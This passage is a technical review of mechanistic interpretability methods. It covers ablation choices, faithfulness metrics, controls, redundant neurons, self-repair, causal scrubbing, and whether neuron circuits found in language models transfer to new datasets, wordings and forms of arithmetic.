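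A zero in this neuron is off-distribution, meaning the model would not produce it on real text. A mean can be off-distribution too. If a neuron's activation is 10 on one text in ten and 0 on the rest, its mean is 1. If a later neuron responds to anything above 0.5, mean ablation triggers that response on every text, so zero ablation would be the better choice.

Ablating several neurons together can produce an off-distribution combination of activations even when each activation is normal on its own. Suppose one neuron is active only after singular nouns and another only after plural ones, so that their activations are always (1, 0) or (0, 1). Zeroing both gives (0, 0), and averaging both gives (0.5, 0.5). Resampling each from a different text gives (0, 0) or (1, 1) half the time. None of these combinations occurs in training, so the model's response to them is weak evidence of how it normally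 works.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the two sources of damage. They call the loss of information "deletion" and the effect of a misleading replacement "spoofing". To keep spoofing to a minimum, they look for the constant

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\ h \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M(x;\ h \leftarrow a)$ is its output with the activation set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. Zero and the mean are constants too, so they can at best equal $a^*$. Resampling amounts to picking a constant at random each time, so its damage is an average over many constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. In the example, the best constant does 0.33 of damage, so at least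 2.31 of zero ablation's 2.64 comes from spoofing.

Zero is probably a less extreme value for a single neuron in Llama than for the neuron in this example. Llama's neurons are gated, and their activations are positive only about half the time, so zero often lies within their normal range. That is less reassuring when researchers zero nearly all the neurons in several layers at once, as Shilov's sufficiency test does, because 86,000 neurons would not normally all be zero together, even if zero is a normal value for each one.

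### How much the choice changes the results

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 Small, using a task called indirect object identification (IOI). In a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". They ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time and measured the damage:

| Method | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's (median component) | Agreement with patching on which components matter most (rank correlation) |
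|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Patching | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as ablating with the best constant, and mean ablation did three times as much. The best constant also removes all information about the input, so the extra damage must come from spoofing. These figures are for whole components, and the gap may be smaller for single neurons.

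The choice of ablation method can even change whether a circuit looks good or poor. With patching, resampling or mean ablation, Li and Janson's search algorithm found circuits that had fewer edges than the hand-made IOI circuit and did 84% to 85% less damage. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less damage than the hand-made one.

Optimal ablation makes circuits look better partly because its constants help them. The constants are the same for every prompt, so they can indicate that a name should come next but not who receives the flowers. Li and Janson also train the constants together with the circuit, so the constants can adapt to whatever remains. A good score therefore shows that the circuit is sufficient with the help of hundreds of well-chosen constants, not that it is sufficient alone.

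*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark paper, uses a simpler version. It trains a constant for each component separately, starting from the component's mean and taking up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent, and then uses these constants to search for circuits. But a constant that works best when one component is removed may work badly when hundreds are.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the hand-made IOI circuit fixed and changed only the test. The original study had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. It replaced the other components with means and specified which token positions each component in the circuit acts at. Other reasonable choices gave different scores:

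| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole components | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Resample instead of using means | Lower, though not reliably so for edges |
| Ablate the components outside the circuit at every position, and those inside it at none | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the means | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Much higher |

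The last change is only in how the results are averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on the first and 1 on the second. Dividing the circuit's total by the full model's total gives 3/4.1, or about 73%. Averaging the separate percentages, 50% and 1,000%, gives 525%.

Scores also varied greatly between prompts, with some extreme outliers. Scores for the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but fails on many individual prompts. They recommend also reporting the worst case.

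Miller and colleagues showed that the choice of ablation method partly determines which circuit counts as correct. They used tiny transformers compiled from known algorithms, so they knew how the models worked. In one model, an edge carries only the position of each token. Positions are encoded the same way in every prompt, so resampling, which replaces the edge's value with one from another prompt, leaves this information intact and the edge seems unnecessary. Zero ablation, which sets the value to zero, destroys the information, so the edge seems essential. Earlier work had searched for circuits with resampling but compared the results with a "correct" circuit that assumed zero ablation, so the search algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

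The choice of ablation depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. Zero ablation makes sense if a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) should include whatever makes the model predict a name. If the circuit only needs to explain how the model chooses between the two names, means over similar sentences are better, because they preserve what the sentences have in common. A faithfulness score of 0.9 means little unless the study also reports what replaced the ablated activations and, if it was a mean, which texts were averaged.

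### Controls

A large effect from removing a group is meaningful only if removing a comparable group has a much smaller effect. The comparison group should be the same size, because removing more neurons usually does more damage. It should come from the same layers, because neurons near the output can affect the logits more directly, while neurons in early layers can disrupt all the later ones. It should also contain the same type of component, since an attention head is much larger than a neuron.

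These three aren't always enough. Most neurons do little on any given prompt, so a random group may be almost entirely inactive. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect in Shilov's "an" experiment, but six chosen at random from the neurons highly active after "an" would have been a stricter control. The shuffled communities are a better control because they contain neurons that had already helped explain a prompt, and only the grouping is random.

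Tests of sufficiency also need controls. One is to remove the whole part of the model under study, as in Shilov's layer necessity test. Another is to test a random group. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for multiple-choice astronomy questions in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which has 386,713 edges between its components. On average, these circuits needed about 100,000 edges, or 26% of the total, to do better than randomly chosen edges. Without the random baseline, smaller circuits could easily have passed for partial explanations.

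Ordinary faithfulness scores were also unstable on questions about marketing. On one of them, the full model preferred the right answer by −0.04 (so it slightly favoured the wrong ones), its preference on the altered question was −0.16, and the circuit's was +0.10. The circuit was right where the model was wrong, and its faithfulness was about 2.15. Wu and Barez therefore use a score that penalises deviations in either direction. If $F$ is the ordinary faithfulness, their score is equivalent to

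$$\mathrm{NDF} = \max\big(0,\ 1 - |1 - F|\big),$$

so circuits with $F = 0.7$ and $F = 1.3$ both score 0.7, and this one scores 0.

Wu and Barez then found much smaller circuits by rewording each question nine times, building a circuit from each of the ten versions, and keeping the one that scored highest on the original question. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of the edges reached an average score of about 0.6. But picking the best of ten inflates the score. If ten circuits had random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best would average 0.91. These circuits should therefore be compared with the best of ten random circuits.

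They also provide evidence that doesn't depend on the selected score. For 32 sentences on which GPT-2 Small showed a strong gender bias, they removed the gender-related features found in the best and worst of ten circuits. The average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" was 0.542 before removal. Removing the features found in the best circuits reduced it by 0.063, compared with 0.011 for the worst. So the score identifies circuits that are more useful for changing the model, although most of the bias remained even with the best ones.

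The completeness score comes from the reverse test, in which researchers remove only the circuit. A bad circuit can pass this test too. Any circuit that contains an MLP block that the whole model depends on will get a good completeness score, even if the rest of the circuit is random.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on circuits of many sizes in small models trained on Python code. Removing any of the circuits severely damaged performance. Larger circuits performed the task better, but removing them did only slightly more damage than removing smaller ones. In these models, the test showed that the circuits mattered but barely distinguished the better ones from the worse ones.

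Researchers can test whether a circuit is enough to produce the behavior by ablating everything outside it, or by running the model on an altered prompt and restoring the circuit's normal activations. Miller and colleagues point out that the restored activations can reach the output through connections that aren't part of the circuit. If a study claims to have found the right edges, ablating all the other edges is therefore the stricter test.

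### Neurons that stand in for each other

Even with a good replacement and good controls, removing neurons one at a time can miss an entire mechanism. The six neurons that promote words starting with a vowel after "an" are a clear example. Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group had passed the tests for necessity and sufficiency, removed all other MLP neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones, and tested all $2^6 = 64$ subsets of the group. These are some of the results, with neurons named by their layer:

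| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
| All except 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |
| 14 and 5 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| 14 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron has by far the largest effect on its own, lowering the divergence by 3.88 when added to an empty group. But removing it from the full group barely changes the divergence, because the other five neurons can replace it. Even the neurons in layers 5 and 12 together lower the divergence more than the layer 14 neuron does alone.

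The damage from removing each of the six neurons separately sums to roughly 0.1 at most, but removing all six together adds 4.50. Someone who tested only single neurons would conclude that none of them matters, although together they account for almost the entire effect.

Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting, in which several neurons push towards the same result and the model can lose some of them with little effect. No neuron has to be a dedicated backup. Suppose each of six neurons raises the logits of vowel words by 2, and the model needs a total increase of 6 to predict one confidently. Together the neurons add 12, so the model can lose three of them before the prediction weakens much.

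Other groups are much more sensitive to losing a single neuron. In the seven-neuron group that copies names such as "Delta", removing one neuron in layer 23 raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so testing neurons one at a time is enough to show that this one is crucial.

If removing one neuron has a large effect, that is good evidence that the model depends on it in that setting, provided the value substituted for its activation doesn't distort the result. A small effect is only weak evidence that the model doesn't depend on it. Ablating a group measures the neurons' combined effect but can't show which of them are responsible, and the effect can be large even if some neurons in the group do nothing.

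Testing every subset would settle this, but it quickly becomes impossible as groups grow. The 42-neuron multiplication group has about 4.4 trillion subsets. A more practical option is to test each neuron twice, once by removing it from the full group and once by keeping it alone, which would take 84 tests for that group. For the "an" group, this would show that the layer 14 neuron is strong and that the others can replace it. It would still miss a pair of neurons that work only together and have a substitute elsewhere in the group.

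The subset results cover only prompts on which the full group of six neurons had already passed, which partly explains the full group's low divergence. The experiment also removed most other neurons in those layers, some of which could provide further redundancy in the intact model.

### Later layers that compensate

When one neuron in the "an" group is removed, the others could keep doing what they did before. In self-repair, by contrast, later parts of the model change their activity in response to an ablation and make up for some of the damage.

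McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensated. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so could make it robust to missing parts. They also found that late MLP layers tend to reduce the probability of the leading answer. If an ablation weakens that answer, these layers may suppress it less, which hides part of the damage.

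In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes when they ran them on ordinary text with single attention heads removed. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overcorrected. The causes included the model's final normalisation and neurons that suppressed the leading answer less after the head was removed.

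Normalisation can compensate for an ablation without any neuron changing its behaviour, because it rescales the residual stream to a standard length. Suppose the stream has a component of 6 in the direction of the right answer and 8 in an unrelated direction. Its length is 10, so normalising it to length 1 makes the answer's component 0.6. If a head supplied 2 of the 6, removing it leaves (4, 8), which has a length of 8.94. The answer's component is then 4/8.94 ≈ 0.45, instead of 0.4 with the original scaling, so normalisation has made up for about a quarter of the loss.

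Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect on the logits with the total effect of removing it. They hold later layers and the normalisation at their original values when measuring the direct effect, and let them adjust when measuring the total effect. If a head adds 2 to the logit of "Dublin" directly but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.8, the rest of the model has compensated for 1.2.

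The total effect is the right measure for predicting what the model will do without the head, while the direct effect is better for describing what the head contributes in normal operation. Ordinary ablation measures only the total effect, so self-repair is another reason why a small effect doesn't prove that a neuron is unused. Self-repair can also mask the effect of removing a whole group, because later layers can still compensate.

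### Causal scrubbing

Most of the tests so far check whether a set of neurons matters, not whether the explanation of what the neurons do is correct. In 2022, Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a stricter method called causal scrubbing, which requires researchers to turn an explanation into claims about which activations can be swapped without changing the model's behaviour.

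Gao and colleagues summarise the method as two conditions. First, if two values of a node mean the same thing according to the explanation, swapping them shouldn't affect performance. Second, if a node is irrelevant according to the explanation, replacing its value with any other value it takes on training data shouldn't affect performance either.

Suppose the hypothesis is that neuron B in the dog example only records whether the noun is plural, and that neuron A is irrelevant. Then B's activation on "The dogs" should be interchangeable with its activation on "The cats", and replacing A's activation with its value from any other text should change nothing. If B also distinguished dogs from cats in a way that affected the verb, the first swap would reveal it, but ordinary ablation wouldn't.

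The full method can require a great deal of computation. Miller and colleagues note that it treats each path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI came closer than most to meeting this standard by building models that are easier to explain. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

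For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a target when every node outside the circuit was fixed at its mean over the training data. The nodes include neurons and the individual channels through which blocks read, write and attend. At equal task performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string.

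The circuits passed both mean ablation tests, but Gao and colleagues say the circuits aren't fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. To check something close to the first condition, they forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values. This often worked, but not for every task. The explanation may still be right in some of the failed cases, because one node has three meaningful values, which mark positions outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

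The second condition was also a problem. In early experiments, circuits performed much worse with random values from the training data than with means. Gao and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because an off-distribution mean should usually harm a circuit's performance. A circuit that passes anyway is therefore unlikely to owe its success to the mean.

That is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance, but these circuits came from a search that used the means. The search could leave out a node that is harmless only at its mean value. Suppose a circuit favours the right answer by a margin of 2, and a node outside it adds +3 or −3 depending on the text, with a mean of 0. Mean ablation leaves the margin at 2, while random values change it to 5 or −1, so the circuit gives the wrong answer half the time. If the full model still gets the task right, something in it must control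 that node, and the explanation omits it.

Gao and colleagues found it substantially easier to get good scores with activation patching than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying on inspection. In one task, for example, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching never tests the part of the model that copies the name. They chose mean ablation because it finds more of the mechanism, even though it makes high scores harder to reach.

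The neuron circuits and communities in Llama passed ablation tests that replaced activations with means or zeros. Even the circuits in models designed to be interpretable don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing, so there is little reason to assume that those in Llama would.

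## Whether groups hold on inputs unlike those used to find them

A neuron group can pass every ablation test on one kind of prompt and do nothing on another. Arora and colleagues, for example, tested their agreement circuits only on sentences from the same templates as those in the search. An out-of-distribution test checks whether a group still works on inputs that differ in kind from the discovery data. (Off-distribution activations are a separate problem, because ablation can produce them on any input.)

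Researchers take four main steps away from the discovery data:

| Change | Example | If the group still works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same template | "The managers" for "The parents" | The search did not just fit the particular examples | The search fitted noise |
| New wording | "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" for "20 + 40 =" | The group does not depend on one phrasing | The model handles the phrasings differently, or the group contains neurons that only serve the template |
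| New dataset for the same ability | Biomedical questions for trivia | The group is not tied to one subject or one way of building a dataset | The neurons track something peculiar to the dataset, or the search is unstable |
| New form of the problem | "Six months after August" for "6 + 8 =" | The model reuses the same computation | The model has separate mechanisms, or does not manage to use a shared one |

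Many studies test neuron groups only on new examples similar to those used to find them. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, looked for neurons behind tasks such as image captioning, then tested the effect of removing them on examples that shared no images with those used in the search. This guards against overfitting, but does not show whether the neurons depend on something all the examples share.

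Researchers can test a neuron group on new inputs by measuring the original group's effect on them, or by repeating the search and checking whether it finds the same neurons. The two results may disagree. For example, if two neurons do the same job, the new search may pick the one that the first search didn't, even though the original neuron still works.

In both cases, a test of transfer is informative only if the group works on the kind of input used to find it. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.05 on those inputs, a score of 0.02 on others is no evidence that it failed to transfer, because it barely reproduced the model's behavior in the first place.

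### From one sentence to others

The simplest way to find neurons for a concept is to take one sentence about it and see which neurons matter. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) argue that neurons found this way don't generalise, and propose starting from an average over many sentences.

They ran GPT-2 large on 2,000 hateful Wikipedia comments and averaged its last-layer vectors over all tokens and comments. They fed this "concept vector" back into the model as if it were a token. Then they removed each neuron in turn, measured how much this changed the probabilities of a list of hate-related words, and kept the ten neurons with the largest effect.

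To test these neurons, they set them to zero and measured how well GPT-2 predicted the last token of ten hateful sentences. The average probability of the right token was 0.000005, and it was similarly low for every sentence. They also tried seven other ways of scoring neurons. These are the results for two methods that selected neurons from a single sentence:

| Neurons chosen by | Source sentence | Test sentence | Probability of the right token |
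|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the neuron | 0 | 0 | 0.0000005 |
| | 0 | 2 | 0.0000005 |
| | 2 | 0 | 0.00015 |
| What the neuron promotes on its own | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| | 0 | 2 | 0.997 |
| | 2 | 0 | 0.57 |

The second method, which Kavuri and colleagues cite as an example of neurons that fail on a new sentence, had little success even on sentence 0, where it had chosen the neurons. The right token remained the model's top prediction after they were removed. The first method did transfer, since removing the neurons it chose on sentence 0 damaged the model's predictions on both sentences more than removing the concept-vector neurons did.

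The first method still did worse on average over the ten sentences, with a probability of 0.10, but succeeding on nine sentences and failing completely on one would give the same average. The concept vector may therefore be more reliable, but the evidence that neurons found using a single sentence don't generalise is weak.

The ten test sentences came from the same 2,000 comments that produced the concept vector, so they weren't held out. The damage from removing the ten neurons may also have nothing to do with hate. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so guessing at random would give the right one a probability of 0.00002, four times the probability the model gave it without those neurons. The model seems to have stopped working altogether, and a test on ordinary sentences would have shown whether it had.

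The method looks more selective on gender. Removing eleven "male" neurons lowered GPT-2's accuracy on biographies of men from 98% to 5% and raised it on biographies of women from 95% to 99%, because the model now chose feminine words for almost everyone.

Kavuri and colleagues also tried removing whole clusters. They recorded each neuron's activation on the concept vector, used k-means to group the neurons by activation, and removed the cluster whose neurons had the largest average effect. Because k-means used only one number per neuron, the neurons in a cluster had similar activations but need not have anything else in common.

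The clusters were much less selective than the individually chosen neurons. In the setting labelled "Cluster of 100", accuracy fell to 17% for men and 10% for women. The test has only two possible answers, so if the model had lost all information about gender, the two accuracies would add up to about 100%, as they would if it always answered "female". They add up to only 27%, so the model usually picked the wrong gender, which a loss of information alone can't explain.

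### New wordings of the same task

The largest test of new wordings is by Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, and compared variants that differed in one respect, such as the number of items or the word order. The tasks were:

- indirect object identification, the "John and Mary" task from earlier;
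- entity binding, where the prompt lists several objects and the box each one is in, and the model has to name the object in a particular box;
- addition, in symbols or in words;
- sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list of names.

For each variant, they used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit with 5% of the edges between the model's components. They then tested it on 200 new prompts of each related variant. If $C_i$ is the circuit for variant $i$, $D_j$ the test prompts for variant $j$, and $f$ the faithfulness, the shortfall when moving from $i$ to $j$ is

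$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j) .$$

The comparison is with the circuit found on the new variant itself, so a variant that is hard for every circuit doesn't count as a failure to transfer. Rai and colleagues counted a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the variation they got by resampling the test prompts, which was typically about 0.06. These are the results for all pairs of variants in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

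| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In about two thirds of the pairs of task variants, at least one variant's circuit did clearly worse on the other variant than that variant's own circuit did. But 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, so the overall figure mostly reflects that task. Circuits for sequence completion always transferred between variants.

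Two tasks can share a mechanism even if circuits transfer between them in only one direction. In Llama, circuits for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but not the reverse, as expected if the longer problem needs everything the shorter one does and more. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms. Yet even these pairs had a median Jaccard similarity of 0.45, meaning that 45% of the edges found in at least one of the two circuits were in both. The median for pairs that transferred in both directions was only slightly higher, at 0.54, so overlap alone is a poor predictor of transfer.

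A circuit can depend on a detail that seems irrelevant, as with entity binding in Qwen. The prompts listed eight objects in eight boxes, and the variants differed only in which box the question was about. The circuit for the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that box and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared more edges and transferred better.

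The shortfall is misleading when faithfulness is low to begin with. If variant $j$'s own circuit scores 0.05 and the imported one scores 0.02, the shortfall is only 0.03, so the pair counts as a successful transfer although neither circuit explains much. A low score on another task can also be mistaken for a failure to transfer when the circuit scores low on its own task. With plain EAP, the entity-binding circuit in Qwen scored only 0.25 on its own task, so its scores of 0.01 and 0.14 on two other tasks are weak evidence that those tasks use different mechanisms. The EAP-IG version scored 0.80 on its own task and 0.18 and 0.26 on the others, which is much stronger evidence.

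Rai and colleagues had to exclude one pair because ablating everything barely changed Qwen's performance on one variant, which made the denominator of the faithfulness formula almost zero. An imported circuit scored 2.49, and resampling the prompts could change the score of the variant's own circuit by more than 1.

### Splitting the dataset before the search

If one task can involve several mechanisms, a circuit search that averages over all the task's examples may merge them. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing two tasks. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found using an equal mix of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Most of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it largely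 combined the two.

A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is one mechanism. But merging doesn't always happen. Plain EAP, run on the same mixture, found a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

The proposed remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, first sorts the examples into groups that seem to rely on similar computations, then finds a circuit for each group. The tested version computes every edge's attribution score on each example, records which edges account for 99% of the total, reduces this record to 20 numbers per example, and uses those numbers to cluster the examples with k-means.

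This worked well when the differences were large. In mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained examples of only one task. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer both ways, the clusters mostly separated the two variants. In four of these pairs, circuits from different clusters also clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth pair showed this pattern more weakly. Random groups showed the pattern in two cases. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than splitting the examples at random.

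The method also needs more human input than its name suggests. Someone has to assemble the examples, and in the tests within a task, Rai and colleagues told the algorithm how many variants to look for. They treat the clusters as hypotheses to test, which seems right given these results.

A circuit can also change when the wording stays the same. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gave Gemma 2 2B problems that add two numbers of one to eight digits each, making 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, he scored every edge by how much ablating it changed performance, without setting a cut-off for which edges belonged to the circuit. He then compared the rankings of edges using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical.

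Linking combinations with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families, including problems with two numbers of equal length, a longer first number or a longer second number. Addition thus seems to involve somewhat different edges depending on whether the longer number comes first or second, and swapping the numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Sun concludes that the model hasn't fully learned that the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

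The number of families depends heavily on the cut-off, and at 0.4 there is only one. The model has over 79,000 edges, and Spearman's correlation gives a swap in rank between two unimportant edges the same weight as an equally large swap between two important ones. Noise among the unimportant edges could therefore make circuits look more different than they are. The accuracy gaps are harder to dismiss, but they don't establish that the model uses separate mechanisms for the two orders, only that it handles one better than the other.

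### Hallucination neurons on new datasets

A language model hallucinates when it makes up an answer. *H-Neurons* (2025) reported that a tiny share of a model's neurons can predict and influence hallucinations. It identified them with a sparse probe, whose L1 penalty gives most neurons a weight of exactly zero. The neurons with nonzero weights are the supposed hallucination neurons.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested this on Gemma 3 4B with questions from TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web search queries). The original method labelled individual tokens. Cavus and colleagues instead asked each question ten times and kept only those the model always or never answered correctly. They computed each neuron's normalised contribution to its layer's output, then trained the probe on these values to tell the two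 kinds of questions apart.

The probe selected ten of 348,160 neurons for TriviaQA, eight for BioASQ and four for NQ-Open. The TriviaQA set shared four neurons with the BioASQ set and one with the NQ-Open set, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open sets shared none. If the TriviaQA and BioASQ sets had been chosen at random, they would share about 0.0002 neurons on average, far fewer than four.

Yet each probe worked to some extent on the other datasets. These are the AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

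| Probe trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| BioASQ | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| NQ-Open | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Both results can be true because many neurons carry nearly the same information. Suppose two neurons both become more active when the model is about to hallucinate. If the first tracks hallucination slightly better in the trivia sample and the second in the web questions, an L1 probe may select only the first for trivia and only the second for web questions. The selections then don't overlap, but the trivia probe still works on web questions because the first neuron also becomes more active with hallucinations there.

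Cavus and colleagues found signs of this. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe left out. They don't report how often a random neuron has such a partner, and with nearly 350,000 candidates it could be common. Stronger evidence comes from resampling a single dataset and repeating the search. The average Jaccard similarity between the selections was 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for NQ-Open, so the choice of neurons is unstable even when the kind of question stays the same.

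Instability alone probably doesn't explain all of the difference between datasets, because the overlap between them was lower still, from 0 to 0.29. Some of the neurons may be specific to a subject. No neuron was common to all three sets, but this means less than it seems because it depends on NQ-Open, where the probe had only four neurons and was a weak detector even on its own data.

The transfer is also less useful than the AUROCs suggest. AUROC measures only whether hallucinations tend to score higher than correct answers, but a monitor also needs a cut-off to flag an answer. The BioASQ probe's ranking partly carried over to the other two datasets, but with its original cut-off its balanced accuracy was about 50% on both, which is no better than guessing.

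It is also unclear whether the probes detect hallucination itself. They learned to separate questions the model always answers correctly from questions it never does. A neuron that responds to obscure names would help with that on any dataset, even if it plays no part in making up answers.

Removing the neurons gives little evidence on whether they cause hallucinations. On TriviaQA, setting nine of them to zero lowered the share of correct answers from 49.6% to 47.2%, only one point below the 48.2% after removing random neurons from the same layers. The reported significance test compares the targeted removal with the intact model, not with the random control. If the neurons caused hallucinations, removing them should have raised accuracy. However, the selection can include neurons that are more active on correct answers, so the effects of removing the two kinds may partly cancel.

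Cavus and colleagues conclude that detecting a behaviour and locating it are separate claims. They suggest testing one neuron in layer 16 further, because it appeared in the results for both TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma and for BioASQ in MedGemma, a medical version of the same model. Nobody has yet reported removing that neuron alone.

### Arithmetic in symbols, words and code

Arithmetic is useful for testing neuron groups on new forms of input, because the same calculation can appear as an equation, a story or a line of code. The starting point is *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), in which Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics". They looked for neurons that matter to each of the four basic operations and classified them by the pattern of numbers that activates them or that they promote. For example, a neuron may respond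 to numbers within a range, to answers with a certain remainder or to two equal numbers.

No single heuristic has to be precise. Suppose that on 26 + 38 one neuron promotes answers between 60 and 70 and another promotes answers ending in 4. Each leaves many candidates, but 64 is the only answer both promote. Some neurons with a clear effect on the answer fitted none of the categories, so the list of heuristics is incomplete.

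Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether a model uses the same neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. They studied Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models. For each operation and form, they took 200 problems that the model answered correctly, using half to find neurons and half to test them. They shortlisted 2,000 neurons per layer with gradients, then ranked these by patching them one at a time. They searched only the final token and layers 16 and above.

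The three rankings agreed most on the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less when lower-ranked neurons were included. Keeping only the neurons common to all three forms, roughly 100 to 500 per layer, and replacing the activations of the other late-layer neurons with their means preserved nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction. Performance on multiplication and division improved more gradually as more neurons were kept. Removing the shared neurons severely reduced performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

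These groups are small compared with a layer of 14,336 neurons, but 100 neurons in each of 16 layers add up to 1,600. The attention heads and all earlier layers also worked normally throughout, so the shared neurons can produce the answer once the rest of the model has identified the calculation.

Naganna and colleagues then tested problems that the model solved in one form but not another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activations in one shared circuit rather than from separate circuits.

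The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the neurons help produce the answer in all three forms. It doesn't establish what causes the failures. A simple probe could usually decode the right answer from the model's residual stream by layer 19, and most of the copied activations come from that layer or later, so copying them may amount to copying the finished answer. That would correct the error wherever it arose, even if an earlier part of the model had processed the word problem incorrectly.

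The shared neurons also don't behave identically in each form. A neuron can belong to several families of heuristics, and on average only 31% of the shared neurons belonged to exactly the same families for symbols, words and code (54% for addition and 20% to 25% for the other operations). Many family labels still overlapped, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.75 between any two forms, well above chance. Naganna and colleagues call the computation "largely form-invariant", which the ablation results support better than the labels do.

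### Adding months with the neurons for numbers

The most convincing transfer is from numbers to calendar and clock questions. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found evidence that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by counting around a circle of twelve months.

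They began with distributed alignment search, a method that learns a few directions in the residual stream that carry a chosen piece of information, such as the answer. If $R$ is a matrix whose columns are these directions, $h_o$ the vector for one prompt and $h_c$ the vector for another, they replace only this information by computing

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top} h_c - R^{\top} h_o) .$$

The directions are right if the model now gives the second prompt's answer. The answer first appeared at the last token after the MLP in layer 18 for addition, months, weekdays and hours.

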